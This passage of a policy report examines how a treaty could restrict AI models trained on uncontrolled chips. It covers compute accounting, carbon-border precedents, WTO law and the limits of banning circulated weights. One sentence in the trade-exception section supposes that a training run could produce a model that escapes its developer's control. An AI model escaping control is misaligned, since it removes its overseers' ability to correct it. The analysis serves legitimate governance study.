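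That does not mean most of the goods involved forced labour. Some importers give up because a supplier won't hand over its records, or because sending a container to another country is cheaper than arguing. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that the published figures do not separate importers who disproved forced labour from those who showed that the law did not apply. The second is surely easier, since it requires only proof of where the materials came from.

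A presumption about models would need an equally practical way to rebut it, such as a certificate from a data centre in a treaty member's territory. Without one, the rule would in effect ban every large model from a non-party.

### Carbon and the price of missing data

The EU's carbon border adjustment charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the emissions released in making them. It has applied in full since January 2026. An importer that wants to use a factory's real emissions needs an accredited verifier to confirm them. Importers without reliable data use default values for the product and country, plus a mark-up. Eurometal's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* puts the mark-up at 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% for 2028.

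The mark-up addresses a weakness seen in the American ozone tax, whose default values let heavy users of solvent pay too little. Suppose the default for a type of steel is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the full charge is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, ignoring the early years' discounts.

| Steel mill | Charge with verified data | Default charge, 2026 | Default charge, 2028 |
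|---|---|---|---|
| Emits 1.8 tonnes | €144 | €176 | €208 |
| Emits 3 tonnes | €240 | €176 | €208 |

The cleaner mill has a growing reason to pay for verification, but even in 2028 the dirtier mill still does better by not reporting its emissions. The EU reduced this problem for some products by setting the default at the 90th percentile of reported emissions, so only about a tenth of the reported figures were higher than the default, even before the mark-up.

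A treaty on models could go further and count every operation without a valid record as controlled, because a share cannot exceed 100%. For example, a developer might train a model with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations under a limit of 25%. If it has records from permitted chips for 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the other 0.5 × 10²⁴ count as controlled. That is about 15% of the total, so the model passes. With no records, the share would be 100%. Developers would therefore gain nothing by hiding records, and an honest developer could lose a few days' logs and still have access to the market.

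### Computing from several clouds

Buyers of certified goods distinguish between segregation and mass balance. Under segregation, a company keeps certified material separate from other material all the way to the customer. Under mass balance, it may mix the two, as long as it sells no more material as certified than it bought as certified. A mill that buys 60 tonnes of certified palm oil and 40 tonnes of other oil can pour them into one tank and sell any 60 tonnes as certified. A bottle sold as certified might contain hardly any certified oil, but the certified growers have still sold their 60 tonnes.

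Segregation is impossible within a single training run. Each group of chips usually processes its own portion of the text, and the computers combine the corrections from every group before changing the weights. If a developer rents chips from two clouds for the same run, both sets affect practically every weight, so no part of the finished model comes from one cloud alone.

Mass balance across a whole company would be worse, because it would let a developer choose on paper which model got the permitted chips. Suppose a company trains two models with 3 × 10²⁴ operations each, one for export and one for its home market. It does 4 × 10²⁴ operations on permitted chips and 2 × 10²⁴ on smuggled ones. Under mass balance, it could count the export model as trained entirely on permitted chips, even if all the smuggled computing had gone into that model and made up 67% of its training.

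The training run is therefore the sensible unit. A treaty could require separate accounts for each run and calculate the direct share within it. Each cloud provider would sign a statement of what its chips did for that run, and a shared register would stop a developer from claiming the same chip-hours for two models.

The developer could still leave out a cloud. An inspector could look for the gap by comparing the clouds' statements with the usual estimate of training compute. If the estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and two clouds account for 1.4 × 10²⁴ and 0.9 × 10²⁴, then 1.0 × 10²⁴, or 30%, is missing. This works only if the developer tells the truth about how much text it used, because an inspector can easily count an open-weight model's parameters but not its training tokens.

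The EU deforestation regulation similarly does not allow mass balance for bulk goods when some of the material is of unknown origin. A trader who fills a silo with soya from forty farms has to declare all forty, and one non-compliant farm can make the whole silo non-compliant.

### The narrow points for models

The AI supply chain has three possible equivalents of the smelter. Chip makers are the smallest group. They know how many chips they made and who first bought them, but chips leave the factory before anyone uses them to train a model, so the makers' records are more like the tag on a bag of ore. Large data centres are the closest match, because they combine the work of thousands of chips into one set of weights.

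Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face come much later, roughly where a retailer would. A platform can ask for documents and compare a model file with known models, but it cannot see the chips that trained it. A developer that sells access to a closed model from its own servers does not need a hosting platform.

A treaty could legally bind data centres in its members' territory, whereas section 1502 never legally bound foreign smelters. A data centre in a non-party country would be as hard to regulate as those smelters are now, and auditing it would matter only if enough customers refused unaudited models.

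### Fraud, cost and diversion

Coltan smugglers may attach genuine tags from real mines to ore from other mines. Similarly, a lawful data centre with idle chips could certify training that was done on smuggled chips elsewhere. Inspectors could catch careless cases by comparing the chip-hours an operator certifies with the most its chips could supply. In 60 days, 2,048 chips can supply at most 2.95 million chip-hours, so if an operator certified 4 million, at least a quarter would be false. But an operator that left half its chips idle could falsely certify the unused hours and still pass this check.

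Paperwork costs small producers more per unit sold. GAO cites an estimate by IMPACT, a nongovernmental organisation, that taxes, fees and transport add 18% to 22% to the cost of legally exporting small-scale gold from Congo's Ituri province, which makes the gold more expensive than the world price. Exporters of industrially mined gold pay a tax of 3.5%. The higher costs give exporters of small-scale gold a strong incentive to smuggle it.

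Small AI developers could be in a similar position if each fine-tuned model needed its own audit. A cheaper rule would let them rely on the original developer's certificate and add a statement from the cloud provider that ran the fine-tuning. The EU exempts small importers from its carbon charge if they stay under an annual limit. SCS Global Services' *What EU Importers and Non-EU Manufacturers Need to Understand About CBAM Verification* explains that the limit applies to an importer's total for the year, so importers can't avoid the charge by splitting shipments. An exemption for small training runs would need a similar safeguard to stop developers from splitting one large run into several.

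Sellers can also send restricted goods to markets that a rule does not cover. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, outside the American rule. An AI developer could similarly use its permitted chips to train a model for export and its smuggled chips to train one for domestic use. It would have to pay for training twice, but a large company could easily afford that at DeepSeek-V3's reported cost of $5.6 million. The treaty's members would keep the model trained on smuggled chips out of their markets without reducing the use of those chips.

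### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

All these regimes depend on checking quantities, but a rule on models could not. Each bag of ore uses up a tag, and a mine can produce only so many bags, so an implausible total can expose fraud. A model from one certified training run can lawfully be copied any number of times, so counting the copies would reveal nothing.

Mistakes would also spread further with models than with goods. If a customs officer wrongly admits a container of shirts, the error affects only that container, but a false certificate for a model would cover every copy until somebody discovered the fraud. By then, customers might have thousands of copies on their own computers. It would therefore make sense to spend far more on checking one model than any customs service spends on a shipment, and to do it before the first sale.

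Detention has no real equivalent for open-weight models either. An importer whose shirts are detained loses money every week and has good reason to find the missing records. A government can similarly block the sale of a closed model until the developer documents its training. But a single download can bring an entire open-weight model across the border, and the person who downloaded it may have no connection with the developer and no training records.

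## Whether world trade law allows restrictions based on how a model was trained

A government that kept out a model because of the chips that trained it could face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members include the United States, China and the EU. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the model's developer could not file one itself. The outcome would depend partly on whether trade law classes a model as a good or a service.

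### Goods, services and downloads

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), first signed in 1947, covers all goods. Article I requires members to treat goods from all other members alike, Article III requires them to treat imports no worse than domestic goods, and Article XI generally forbids import bans and quotas. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995, is looser. A member must treat services from all other members alike, apart from any exemptions it has listed, but it has to open its market only in the sectors where it promised to.

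Selling access to a closed model looks like a service, because the customer sends text and a computer abroad processes it. The United States and the EU both promised open markets in computer services in the 1990s, and those promises may cover chatbots even though nobody had them in mind at the time. In US–Gambling (2005), Antigua challenged American laws that stopped foreign companies from taking bets over the internet. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, held that a total ban on remote supply was a quota of zero, which the United States had given up the right to impose when it opened its market in recreational services. The United States apparently hadn't realized that those services included gambling.

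Downloaded weights are harder to classify as goods or services. WTO members have never agreed whether a file that would be a good on a disc becomes a service when it arrives over the internet. The WTO's work programme leaves the question open, because its definition of e-commerce covers both "goods and services" delivered electronically, as the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial* notes.

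| How the customer gets the model | Likely class | What a ban would have to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| On a disc, or installed on an imported server | Good | GATT, in full |
| As a download | Unsettled | GATT or GATS |
| As access over the internet | Service | GATS: equal treatment of members, plus any promise to open the market |

WTO members used to have at least one common rule for downloads, a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions. They agreed to it in 1998 and kept renewing it. It expired on 30 March 2026 after a ministerial conference in Cameroon failed to extend it, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that the other 164 members supported.

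Smaller groups of members have partly replaced the lapsed moratorium. The Nation's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses* reports that the United States and 18 other members, including Japan and South Korea, made a separate pact in May not to charge such duties. By then Turkey had withdrawn its objection to the wider extension of the moratorium, but Brazil had not. PwC (2026) counts 66 members, with about 70% of world trade, that intend to apply an e-commerce agreement containing its own ban on duties. That agreement's status was disputed at a meeting on 5–6 October, where the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting its deposit and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). The meeting ended without reviving the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General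 Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The moratorium's lapse makes little difference to a ban on models, since the moratorium covered only duties. It could matter for a milder rule like the American ozone tax. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) notes that no WTO-wide commitment now prevents duties on downloads, so a country outside the smaller pacts could charge them on models that lack training records. The country would need a tariff line for such models. Indonesia created lines for digital goods in 2018, when it added a chapter for software and other digital goods to its national tariff and set the rate at zero.

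### When two models are "like products"

The equal-treatment duties in Articles I and III apply to "like products", a term GATT does not define. Since 1970, panels (the small groups of experts who hear trade disputes) have usually compared products' physical properties, uses and tariff codes, and asked whether consumers see them as substitutes. In EC–Asbestos (2001), the Appellate Body treated likeness as a question of how much two products compete.

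Suppose a French company trains a model on chips that a treaty has authorised, and a Chinese company trains an equally capable one on smuggled chips. The models do the same jobs at the same price, and a customer can switch between them by changing a line of code. Their weights differ, and the Chinese model may carry a hardware fingerprint, but no user would notice these differences, so a panel would very probably find the models alike.

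A danger in the product itself can make two otherwise similar products unlike. In the asbestos case, Canada challenged a French ban on building materials that contained the fibre. The Appellate Body held that asbestos's ability to cause cancer was a physical difference that a panel had to consider, and that Canada had not shown asbestos and its substitutes to be like products. By the same reasoning, a model that helps people make weapons may be unlike one that refuses. But an official would find that difference by testing the models, whichever chips had trained them.

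A rule about training chips is a process-based measure, meaning that it depends on how a product was made and not on its physical properties. If such a rule let in a French model but barred a comparable Chinese one, it would treat like products from two countries differently. If models are goods, an import ban would also breach Article XI of GATT, which applies whether or not the products are alike. A ban based on training chips would therefore almost certainly break GATT's basic rules, and its defenders would have to rely on the agreement's exceptions.

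### From chemical taxes to palm oil

A tax might not need an exception. In 1986 the United States taxed certain chemicals to pay for cleaning up toxic waste under its Superfund programme, and placed a matching tax on imported substances made from those chemicals. The European Economic Community and Canada objected, but the panel in US–Superfund (1987) upheld the matching tax because GATT lets a member tax an import to match a domestic tax on an article used to produce it.

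The law also set a penalty rate of 5% of the import's value if the importer did not report which chemicals its supplier had used. The panel thought this rate could breach GATT, since it might exceed the tax on American goods, but let it stand because the Treasury could avoid using it. A treaty that assigned harsh default values to developers without records could meet the same objection.

The precedent applies better to a solvent than to a chip, because a chip is a machine and is not used up in making the product. When GATT members studied border taxes in 1970, they could not agree on whether a country could adjust its border taxes to account for taxes on machinery and energy.

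A ban needs Article XX, which lets members depart from GATT for certain purposes, including measures that are:

- necessary to protect public morals (paragraph a)
- necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health (paragraph b)
- related to conserving exhaustible natural resources (paragraph g)

Under the article's opening clause, a government also may not apply such a measure as a disguised restriction on trade, or in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

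The Tuna–Dolphin cases tested whether these exceptions covered restrictions based on how a product was made. American law barred imports of yellowfin tuna from countries whose fleets killed too many dolphins in their nets. Mexico complained, and in 1991 a panel ruled against the United States. It reasoned that the dolphin rules did not regulate tuna as a product, so the embargo was a forbidden import ban. It also found that Article XX did not let a country protect animals outside its own territory.

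The panel also objected to how the law set the limit. Mexico's kill rate could not exceed 1.25 times the rate of American boats in the same period, so Mexican crews could not know the limit until the season was over. The compute threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule moved with the best model on the market. A threshold like that could draw a similar complaint if it tightened without notice.

In 1994 a second panel considered the US embargo on tuna from countries that had bought tuna from an embargoed state. The panel accepted that a country could act to protect resources abroad, but it still ruled against the United States because the embargo could save dolphins only by forcing other governments to change their policies. That reasoning would rule out any trade measure meant to bring outsiders into a treaty. But GATT members adopted neither panel's report, so neither is binding.

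The Appellate Body took a more permissive view in US–Shrimp (1998). The United States admitted shrimp only from countries it had certified as protecting sea turtles, usually by requiring boats to fit their nets with an escape hatch. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body held that turtles were an exhaustible resource, that they migrated through American waters, and that a measure could fall under Article XX even if it made market access depend on the exporting country's policies.

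The United States lost because of how it had applied the law. It required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their local conditions. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious effort to negotiate with the four Asian complainants. It also rejected shrimp from boats that used turtle escape hatches if their country lacked a certificate. After the ruling, the United States accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and opened talks in Asia. Malaysia challenged the revised measure, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001, although the talks had not yet produced a treaty.

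EC–Seal Products (2014) extended this approach to moral objections. The EU had banned seal products because its public found commercial seal hunting cruel, but it made an exception for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Permitted and banned pelts looked the same, and the panel treated them as like products. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but it objected to the exception. In practice, the exception admitted nearly all of Greenland's seal products, including some from hunts that looked rather commercial, and the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use it.

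The most recent rulings concern palm oil. EU countries may count biofuels towards their renewable energy targets, but the EU limited how much they could count from crops whose expansion was destroying a lot of forest, and planned to phase these fuels out of the targets by 2030. Palm oil was the only crop that met the criteria. Panels ruled on a complaint by Malaysia in March 2024 and on one by Indonesia in January 2025. They accepted that the EU could act on emissions from land cleared abroad, and mostly criticized how it administered the measures. The EU had not reviewed its data on deforestation in time, and its procedure for certifying low-risk palm oil was flawed.

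Since 1998, when these governments have lost, it has mostly been because they applied their rules unfairly, not because they regulated how a foreign product is made. That is encouraging for a rule based on which chips trained a model, although the past cases concerned turtles, seals and forests, which are much more familiar subjects than training runs.

### Which exception fits a safety aim

Paragraph (b), on life and health, is the natural choice. GATS has an equivalent, so the argument would be much the same for access sold over the internet. Paragraph (g), on natural resources, fits badly because safety from AI is not a natural resource. Its text, as given in the Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 8 General Exceptions* (2021), also requires matching limits at home. A treaty that restricted its own members' training would easily meet that condition.

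Another paragraph of Article XX covers measures needed to secure compliance with "laws or regulations", but it would not let members enforce the treaty itself. In Mexico–Soft Drinks (2006), Mexico defended a tax on drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar as a way to make the United States honour a trade agreement. The Appellate Body ruled that the phrase meant a country's own rules, not another country's international obligations. A government might still use the paragraph to justify restricting models trained on chips smuggled in breach of its own export law.

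Under paragraph (b), a panel would ask how important the aim was and how much the ban contributed to it, and then whether a measure less harmful to trade would work as well. A government that defended the ban as a way to keep dangerous models away from its public would probably lose, because it could test the models instead.

The government would do better to argue that the training itself is dangerous. An uninspected training run could produce a model that escapes its developer's control or ends up with criminals, and the harm could cross borders even if nobody exported the model. Tests at the border cannot make that run safer, but a trade restriction that cut the developer's foreign income might make its next run smaller. The size of this effect is uncertain because a company could recover the cost of a run like DeepSeek-V3's from domestic sales. In Brazil–Retreaded Tyres (2007), the Appellate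 Body accepted a reasoned argument, without exact figures, that a ban would help over time. The government would still have to explain why losing foreign sales would change what developers trained.

The government imposing the restriction would also have to avoid defending it on commercial grounds. If ministers said the rule protected companies losing business to an unrestricted rival, a complainant would quote them as evidence of a disguised restriction on trade.

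The opening clause would be the main difficulty for a treaty that allowed its own members to train models on controlled chips. Members could justify the difference in treatment by pointing to their inspections, but they would then have to accept comparable inspections of an outsider's training. A Chinese company that trained a model in an inspected Malaysian data centre would be like the shrimp boat with the escape hatch. Banning its model merely because China had not joined the treaty would be hard to defend.

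A rebuttable presumption would have to pass the same test. It would probably fail if honest developers had no practical way to rebut it, or if officials accepted certificates only from data centres in treaty member states.

### What a treaty open to all would add

The ozone negotiators worried about this before they finished their treaty. In February 1987 a group studying the trade clauses provisionally concluded that parties could treat non-parties differently under paragraph (b), and possibly (g), if the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. According to UNEP's *Report of the Sub-Group on Trade Issues* (1987), several experts thought the restrictions would not discriminate at all if non-parties could avoid them by showing they complied with the treaty's limits. The final treaty contains such an exemption.

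UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that in April GATT's legal expert advised the group that the ozone treaty's trade article would be in order under paragraph (b). He stressed, however, that GATT's members would decide if one of them complained. He added that a challenge became more likely the more commodities the treaty controlled, which he described as a practical point, not a legal one. The draft before the group already provided for a possible ban on products "produced with" the chemicals, so his advice covered a made-with clause, though only as one that the parties might adopt later. No GATT or WTO member ever brought a case against the treaty's trade restrictions, perhaps because almost every country joined.

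A treaty open to every country helps because negotiating it is evidence of the serious effort that was missing in the shrimp case, and because its standards are less likely to look like one country's preferences. But the treaty does not cancel the WTO rights of states that stay out. In 2001 WTO members agreed to negotiate on how trade obligations in environmental treaties fit with WTO rules. New Zealand's 2002 paper *Negotiations Under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Ministerial Declaration* shows that this mandate concerned rules "as among parties" to a treaty, which left out non-parties. Members never adopted an earlier proposal, listed by the WTO, to reverse the burden of proof under Article XX for trade measures that a treaty specifically required.

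The treaty would also need to accommodate Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan is a WTO member but usually cannot join treaties open only to states. Exempting non-parties that comply with the treaty would solve the problem, as it could have done under the ozone treaty, which Taiwan also could not join.

The members of the Kimberley Process, the scheme against conflict diamonds, chose to seek a waiver rather than rely on the exceptions. In May 2003 the WTO waived Articles I, XI and XIII (which requires quotas and bans to apply evenly to all countries) so that they could ban trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. The White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) explains that any WTO member could gain coverage by notifying the organisation. The first waiver ran to the end of 2006. Members have renewed it several times since,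 and another request was on the agenda in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024).

Some trade lawyers thought the waiver unnecessary, because Article XX might already have excused the bans, and feared that granting it would make trade measures under other treaties look unlawful unless they had waivers too. The stated reason for granting it was legal certainty. A waiver would be the safest basis for a made-with rule on models, but it needs the approval of three-quarters of WTO members, who in practice decide by consensus. Nearly every producer supported the diamond scheme, but a large AI power that had refused to join the treaty would be unlikely to agree to a waiver aimed at itself.

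### The security exception

Governments that regard AI as a matter of national security may prefer Article XXI, which has no clause against arbitrary discrimination. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for armed forces, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each member judges for itself whether the article applies.

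In Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019), a panel rejected that view but still ruled for Russia, which had invoked the exception to defend its restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Central Asia. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and it described an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, or a grave crisis in or around a state. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified. Russia could then decide what its security required, as long as it acted in good faith and the restrictions were plausibly connected with the emergency.

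The United States lost on the same point in December 2022. It had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, arguing that excess production abroad was weakening industries its armed forces relied on. Panels hearing complaints from China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey found that the excess production was not an emergency in international relations.

A permanent ban on models from every non-party would look more like the steel tariffs than the Russian restrictions. Neither commercial rivalry in AI nor a general fear of what future models may do is an emergency of this kind. The exception would be more useful against a particular state in a serious crisis, for example after its government had used AI in a major attack. A narrow rule on models supplied to armed forces might also fit the provision on military supplies, if a model counts as a good.

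Article XXI separately protects measures that a member takes under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace. Under the American diamond law, a binding Security Council resolution could have replaced the waiver. The United States and China would both have to agree to such a resolution on AI, since each has a veto.

### What could happen in a dispute

If China stayed outside the treaty and challenged an EU ban on models trained on smuggled chips, the EU's best defence would be that the ban applies whatever the developer's nationality. It would block an American developer that used smuggled chips but allow a Chinese developer with sound records to sell its model. The EU could add that the risk crosses borders, that China had a real chance to join the treaty, and that regulators cannot police training by testing the finished model. This defence could succeed under the reasoning in the shrimp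 and palm oil cases.

China's best reply would be that the restriction is unnecessary, because the EU would be excluding a model as safe as its competitors on the uncertain theory that lost sales would reduce training in another country. China could also point to honest developers who had no accepted way to prove which chips they used, though the EU could meet that objection by building a workable system of proof. The first objection is harder to answer, and it would probably defeat the EU's case for restricting open-weight models, because their developers may have little foreign income to lose.

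Whichever side won, the ruling could be hard to enforce. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which prevents the panel's report from becoming binding. The United States did this after the steel rulings. Such appeals restore much of the veto that losing governments had before 1995, when GATT members could adopt a report only by consensus.

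Some WTO members have set up a substitute appeals system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which arbitrators hear appeals between them. In the December 2024 statement, Canada regretted that talks on repairing the WTO's own system had not succeeded and invited other members to join the arrangement. The EU and China belong to it, so a dispute between them could end in a binding decision. The United States does not, so it could keep an American ban in place after losing to China. China would then have to accept the ban or retaliate without WTO approval, and it might retaliate without waiting for a panel.

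## What can be enforced once weights circulate

A government whose ban survived a WTO challenge would still have to enforce it against a file that doesn't go through customs. DeepSeek-V3 takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. If everyone who had the file sent it to one new person every hour and a half, a single copy would become 1,024 in about 15 hours.

Withdrawing a model does not disable copies that people have already downloaded. If DeepSeek deleted V3 from its servers, those copies would still work, because running the weights requires no contact with DeepSeek. A website can block exact copies by comparing hashes, but this method misses altered ones. Investigators can often trace an altered copy to the model it came from, but only after someone finds the copy.

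### Four files that governments and companies tried to control

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a crime. PGP spread over the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules covered encryption code on a disk but generally not the same code on paper, so PGP's supporters printed the source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them.

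Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the code and, at first, for the academic paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read and that cryptographers use it to explain ideas, as economists use graphs.

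The ruling never became a binding precedent. The full court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case, according to the encyclopedia article *Bernstein v. United States*, and the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000 before there was a new decision.

The second file, DeCSS, was a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. A Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, posted it in October 1999. Film studios sued the American hacker magazine *2600* under a copyright law that bans the distribution of such tools. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting or linking to it, because the law regulated what the program did. The magazine obeyed, but other people printed the code on T-shirts. In a separate case in 2004, a California court found that the code had probably stopped being a trade secret because so many people already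 had it.

Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol in May 2013. Within days, the State Department demanded their removal, citing the arms export rules. The group complied, but it said the files had already been downloaded about 100,000 times, and copies remained on file-sharing sites. After years of litigation, the government moved these files to BIS's export rules in 2020, where they remained controlled.

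The fourth case involved model weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted or linked to the weights, but copies kept circulating, and hobbyists were soon running the smallest model on laptops. Two senators wrote to ask Meta how it had assessed the risk of a leak. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

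None of these efforts removed the file from circulation. The law affected people and companies that a court or agency could identify, such as the magazine and Defense Distributed. A government has more such targets with a large AI model than it had with PGP, because the model needs expensive hardware to run. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas V3's weights would not fit in the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte H100s. A company that offers V3 to thousands of customers therefore needs a data centre, which officials can find. Smaller models, including those distilled from larger ones, can still run on a laptop.

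### Why export law leaves published files alone

American export law mostly doesn't control files that anyone can get. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is enough. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains that this exclusion covers most open-source software.

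Encryption kept special treatment for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed mass-market encryption programs from the agency's rules if they were publicly available in object code. By then, twenty years after PGP's release, regulators had largely accepted that such programs were widespread. The Bureau's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* now uses free apps posted online as a standard example of an excluded item.

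The AI Diffusion Rule followed the same approach. Its security guidelines for approved data centres, as AGORA reproduces them, ended with a statement that nothing in them applied to or prevented the "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". The word "intentional" leaves the status of leaked weights unclear. A thief who posts a file may set no conditions on sharing it, but the developer's licence, like LLaMA's, may forbid sharing.

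The exclusion has both a practical and a free-speech basis, although how far the Constitution protects weights is uncertain. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that their ruling was narrow. They expressed no opinion on object code and said that much software surely was not expressive. Weights look more like object code than source code, since a list of 671 billion numbers explains nothing to a person reading it. Judge Nelson, who dissented, argued that most people wanted encryption code to use it, not to discuss it. That is even more true of a chatbot's weights. However, researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can study them and check the researchers' results.

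The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, that no deadline applied once an application reached the president, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. A rule with a fixed compute threshold, a time limit and judicial review could avoid these faults and would be easier to defend.

An American restriction on weights arriving from abroad would raise a related legal problem. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Congress has also barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to restrict imports of "informational materials". It is unsettled whether model weights count as such materials, so a president who wanted to keep them out would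 have a stronger legal basis under a new law.

The government can narrow the exclusion for published information, as it has for gun files. Under Section 734.7, a file that a machine can use directly to produce a firearm stays under control even if someone posts it online. BIS could write a similar clause for weights, but it would mainly bind American publishers and websites, and the developers that treaty members would worry about are in countries outside the treaty.

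### Preventing people from having the file

The most ambitious aim would be to keep people in the treaty's territory from possessing a restricted model at all. The treaty's members could order hosting platforms such as Hugging Face to take the model down. The platforms would probably obey, but they would have to act very quickly. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted more than 500 models other developers had derived from it, with 2.5 million downloads in total, about five times as many as R1 itself.

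Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times. Still, when the first regulator acted against DeepSeek at the end of that month, removing the original from Hugging Face would have left hundreds of variants to find, along with all the copies on private computers. The regulators' orders applied only to the app, so their citizens could still download the weights.

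Preventing people from obtaining a model's weights is more realistic before release. Under the Diffusion Rule's guidelines, data centres had to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to controlled weights, and to add further protection if the whole file could get out in six months or less. A file the size of V3 would reach that threshold at only 43 kilobytes per second. These precautions help only if the developer wants to keep its weights secret.

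### Denying the developer revenue

If the aim is to deprive a foreign developer of income, copies of the weights already in circulation matter less, because most of them earn the developer nothing. A government would act against the developer's app, its paid access and any partner that shares revenue with it. It can bind app stores, payment companies and corporate customers by law, even if it cannot bind the developer.

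App stores are the easiest place to act. A 2024 American law set fines of up to $5,000 per user for companies that distributed or hosted TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Supreme Court upheld the law, and Apple and Google removed the app when it took effect in January 2025. They restored it a few weeks later, after the government assured them it would not enforce the law.

Authorities in Europe and Asia took similar action against DeepSeek's app, mainly over privacy, because its policy was to store users' requests and uploaded files in China. Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?* reports that the app disappeared from both app stores in Italy at the end of January 2025. DeepSeek had told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google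 as illegal content and asked them to consider blocking it.

South Korea got a better response. It halted new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*, although people could still use the website. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms for Korean users. Changing a privacy policy costs much less than changing the chips used for training, but the episode shows that DeepSeek would accept some conditions to get back into a market.

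GZERO Media points out that virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, make software hard to ban. This is a serious weakness in a ban meant to stop individuals, but matters much less in one meant to deny revenue. A bank that wants to build a model into its customer service needs a contract, an invoice and technical support, and it will not get these through a VPN.

A rule against revenue also has to distinguish the developer's sales from other people's. If an American cloud company downloads V3 and charges customers to use it, DeepSeek earns nothing from those sales unless the company has agreed to pay it. Banning that service would hurt an American business without reducing DeepSeek's income. Cursor's authorised use of Moonshot's Kimi could be different if the arrangement included payments to Moonshot. A government could ban such payments and require hosts to disclose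 them, while leaving the model available.

### Keeping a model out of government and large companies

Governments have the most control over what they use themselves. On 4 February 2025, Australia ordered its agencies to block DeepSeek's products, apps and web services and to remove any they found, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Countries across the world are scrutinising DeepSeek over privacy concerns* (2026). In July 2025, the Czech government barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's services, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026).

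American agencies and states acted at about the same time. The Pentagon blocked access to DeepSeek in January 2025 after reports that staff had already used it on official devices, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. Texas was among the first states to ban it from government devices. A year later, the state added more AI linked to China to its list of prohibited technologies, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026).

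Many of these orders were meant to stop data from reaching China. That concern largely disappears if an agency runs the weights on its own computers, so a ban on the app need not cover the model. Congress went further in the annual defence act for 2026, which required the Defense Department to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, within 30 days (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*). Contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The secretary of defence can grant waivers for purposes such as research, testing and essential missions. A separate provision bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604*).

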